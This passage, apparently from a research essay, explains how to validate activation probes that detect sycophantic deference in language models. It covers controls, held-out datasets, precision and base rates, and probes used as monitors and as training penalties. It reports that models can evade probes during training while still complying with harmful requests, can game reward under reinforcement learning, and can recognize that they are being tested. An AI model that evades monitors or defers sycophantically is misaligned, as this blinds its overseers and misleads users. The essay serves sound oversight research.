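| Both | 16% | 9% |

Twins barely reduced false alarms on look-alikes, so a control has to match the specific shortcut it is meant to remove. The final probe, also trained on attacks without special formatting, ranked attacks above their twins with an AUROC of 0.98. But in unfamiliar applications, it flagged only 58% of unformatted attacks at the default threshold, while the standard probe flagged 95%.

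One control for a deference probe is the same conversation with the user's claim replaced by a neutral remark. Another is an apologetic reply to a user who was right. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used a control like the second when they built a sycophancy probe. Genuine agreement made up 29% of their negative examples, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting agreement. They trained it on subjects such as cities and Spanish vocabulary, and tested it on arithmetic.

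Every sycophantic reply in the data is false and every other reply is true, so a probe that only detects false statements would still pass both the control and the change of subject. Adding false replies that disagree with the user would expose such a probe, because it would label them sycophantic.

### Holding out whole datasets

Splitting a dataset into training and test portions leaves its quirks in both. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how this affects probes for malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the rest, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

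A separate classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset from the activations with 96.6% accuracy. Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognizing the source was enough to know the label. But there was still a gap of 12.5 points on a group of datasets that contained both kinds.

To find the features responsible, Fomin compared each feature's weight w in the full classifier with its weight w₋ᵢ when dataset i was missing from training:

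retention = smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets i

If a feature's weight falls from 2 to 0.4 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 0.2, and most of its apparent usefulness came from that dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the top features were shortcuts of this kind. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples or projecting out the directions that identify datasets, did not close the gap.

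If a researcher took examples of deference from a dataset of popular misconceptions and examples of warranted updating from a dataset of retrieved documents, the probe could succeed by recognizing documents. Researchers should draw both kinds of example from each dataset, and still test the probe on a dataset that was not used to train it.

### New wordings, later turns and other speakers

The remaining checks change the conversation itself.

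| Change to the test | What a failing probe relied on | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| The user guesses, asks or insists | Phrases such as "I'm sure" | Scores follow the phrasing even when the model's answer doesn't change |
| The user pushes back over several turns | The length of the conversation | Scores also rise when the user asks only neutral follow-up questions |
| A friend or stranger makes the same unsupported claim | Words that mark the user's own opinion | The probe misses answers that follow the claim |
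| A reliable source supports the new answer | Any change of answer | The probe flags warranted updates as often as deference |

A prompt's wording affects whether the model defers. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work in which statements produced more sycophancy than questions, and expressions of certainty and first-person phrasing increased it. A probe that detected only "I'm sure" would therefore seem to predict deference in ordinary conversations. To prevent this, each phrasing should appear equally often with deferring and non-deferring answers. Rewording alone is too easy a test, as results from Shapira and colleagues' sycophancy probe show.

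For longer conversations, Yao and colleagues describe SYCON Bench, a benchmark that records the turn at which a model first gives in and how often it changes its answer. A researcher could compare the probe's scores just before and after the model gives in, then compare both with scores from the same turns of a neutral conversation.

A probe that responds equally to unsupported claims from users and strangers may still work, but it may be detecting that the model is following weak claims in general, and the researcher should then describe it that way. Flagging updates that the model had good reason to make is a more serious failure, because a probe that doesn't distinguish these from deference isn't detecting deference.

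### Base rates and false alarms

Suppose users assert something in 10,000 conversations and the model defers in 500 of them. A probe that catches 80% of the deferring answers flags 400. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,500, that adds 950 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that really are deferential, is 400 out of 1,350, or about 30%. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it wrongly flags only 95, and its precision rises to about 81%.

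If b is the share of answers that are deferential, t the share of those that the probe catches, and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = bt / [bt + (1 − b)f]

For a model that defers in only 1% of conversations, precision would be about 45% even with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A high AUROC doesn't show that a probe is reliable enough to use, because AUROC ignores the base rate and averages over all thresholds. Two probes can both have an AUROC of 0.95 on the same 500 deferring and 9,500 ordinary answers but differ greatly in precision. The first ranks 5% of the ordinary answers above every deferring answer and makes no other mistakes. It has to flag 475 ordinary answers before it catches any deference, so its precision can't exceed about 51%. The second ranks 5% of the deferring answers below every ordinary answer and makes no other mistakes. With the right threshold, it catches 475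 of the 500 deferring answers with no false alarms.

A low overall false-alarm rate can also hide the most important errors, which are flags on warranted updates. If 100 of the 9,500 ordinary answers are warranted updates, a probe that flags 95 of them and nothing else has a false-alarm rate of 1%. A system that restored the model's original answer after each flag would undo 95 of the 100 warranted updates. Researchers should therefore report the rate for warranted updates separately, at the threshold they intend to use.

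### Monitoring and auditing

Low precision is acceptable in a monitor if a flagged answer only triggers a second check. In the example with 30% precision, a larger model would review 1,350 answers instead of 10,000, but it would not review the 100 deferring answers that the probe missed.

Laboratories already use probes in this way for other risks. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google trained them on traffic from one product and tested them on traffic from another. The tests also included look-alikes, which were harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

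An audit before release has a different aim, which is to estimate how often a model defers. False alarms matter less here if the auditor knows how common they are:

b = (share flagged − f) / (t − f)

In the example, the probe flags 13.5% of answers, and the formula with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1 gives the correct rate of 5%. But if the false-alarm rate on the new model is 12%, the probe flags 15.4%, and an auditor who still uses f = 0.1 will estimate 7.7%. The auditor therefore has to measure t and f again for each model, using answers where the model's behavior already makes clear whether it deferred. A probe is most useful where behavioral tests are unreliable, for example because the model recognizes that it is being tested.

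Anthropic has used internal methods to address that problem. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model in February 2026, listed deception and sycophancy evaluations under work on inhibiting the model's internal representations of being evaluated. Anthropic was thus changing an internal signal to check its behavioral tests, rather than detecting sycophancy from the model's activations.

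Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes testing for sycophancy with prompts and an automated auditor, and has a separate section on the model's internals. In April 2026, Anthropic also reported monitoring the internal activations of Claude Mythos Preview on a large scale, using transcripts from reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether any of this work included a readout for sycophancy.

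### Rewarding a model for a low probe score

Developers can also use a probe's score as a training signal. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested an early form of this idea. They placed a probe inside the reward model, the network that scores candidate answers, and subtracted its sycophancy score S from the ordinary reward R:

new reward = R − λS

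where λ sets the size of the penalty. Say a flattering answer has a reward of 3 and a sycophancy score of 2, while a candid answer has a reward of 2.5 and a score of −1. With λ = 0.5, their new rewards are 2 and 3, so the candid answer wins.

Training the probe only on opinions would have taught it to penalize all agreement. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added factual examples in which agreeing with a user who was right counted as non-sycophantic. They then had a language model write up to 32 comments on each poem and selected the one with the highest reward. With UltraRM's ordinary reward, choosing from more comments made the selected feedback follow the user's opinion of the poem more closely. With the new reward, the feedback followed the user's opinion less closely. GPT-4 judged the tone of the feedback, so this result did not depend on the probe's scores.

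The experiment did not retrain the model that wrote the comments, so it could not show whether a model would learn to evade the probe. A model in training could stop deferring, or it could keep deferring while its activations change so that the probe no longer detects the deference.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studied harmful requests and honesty. When the researchers penalized a model using a fixed probe for harmfulness, the penalty fell to zero but the model kept complying with harmful requests. When they updated the probe after each training step, the model complied less often.

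Their honesty test is closer to deference, because it measures whether a model under pressure contradicts a belief it has stated elsewhere. Training Qwen3-14B against continuously updated probes raised its honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New probes could still separate honest from dishonest examples, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, but those examples came from a prepared dataset, so the result doesn't show that a new probe would catch the trained model's own remaining dishonesty.

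A low score also doesn't indicate what a good answer would be. After training against a harmfulness probe, one model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a chicken fajita recipe, which it called a "bomb dish". A model trained against a deference probe might avoid the penalty by never committing to an answer, or by rejecting every correction.

The training method matters too. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) trained Gemma-3-1B to prefer whichever of its own replies a probe rated least toxic. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and newly trained probes still had an AUROC of 0.926. In another experiment, Wehner and Fritz trained the model on toxic comments and added the probe's score to the training loss. The share of toxic replies was 35% with this penalty and 38% without it, and the probe used in training became slightly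 less accurate. They suggest that a direct penalty lets the model learn how to shift its activations away from the probe, while a preference between replies does not. They ran each experiment only once, so the small differences may be noise.

If a probe relies on a shortcut that earlier checks missed, a model may easily evade the probe. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that probes that averaged over a reply or read only its last token were sensitive to length, and that the model easily evaded them as its replies grew longer during training. The researchers switched to a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily.

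None of these experiments from 2025 and 2026 trained a model against a probe for deference. Such an experiment would need an independent behavioral test, a newly trained probe, and a measure of how often the model still accepts good corrections. Even if deference fell, the components that produce it might remain, as most of Pandey's shared heads did after sycophancy training.

Developers can also leave the probe out of training and keep it as an independent check. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, rewarded models for what they wrote, with separate terms for resisting pressure and for using the evidence in the prompt. This reduced sycophancy in all five models they trained, without rewarding the models for hiding a signal from a probe.

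### Who can run these checks

Anyone who has the test prompts can run a text-only baseline, and the precision calculation needs only the base rate and the probe's error rates. The other checks require access to the model's activations. As Gupta and Tembey point out, a company that runs an open-weight model has this access, but someone who uses a model only through an API does not. Outsiders therefore can't run these checks on a deference probe for the OpenAI and Anthropic models in Shapira and colleagues' behavioral experiments unless the developer gives them access. Papadatos and Freedman's method also needs the reward model, which is unavailable for many leading systems.

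If researchers published their saved activations, others could run some of these checks without the model's weights. Li and colleagues planned to release theirs so that others could retrain the probe and score the controls. Testing new phrasings or speakers would still require someone with access to the model to run it again.
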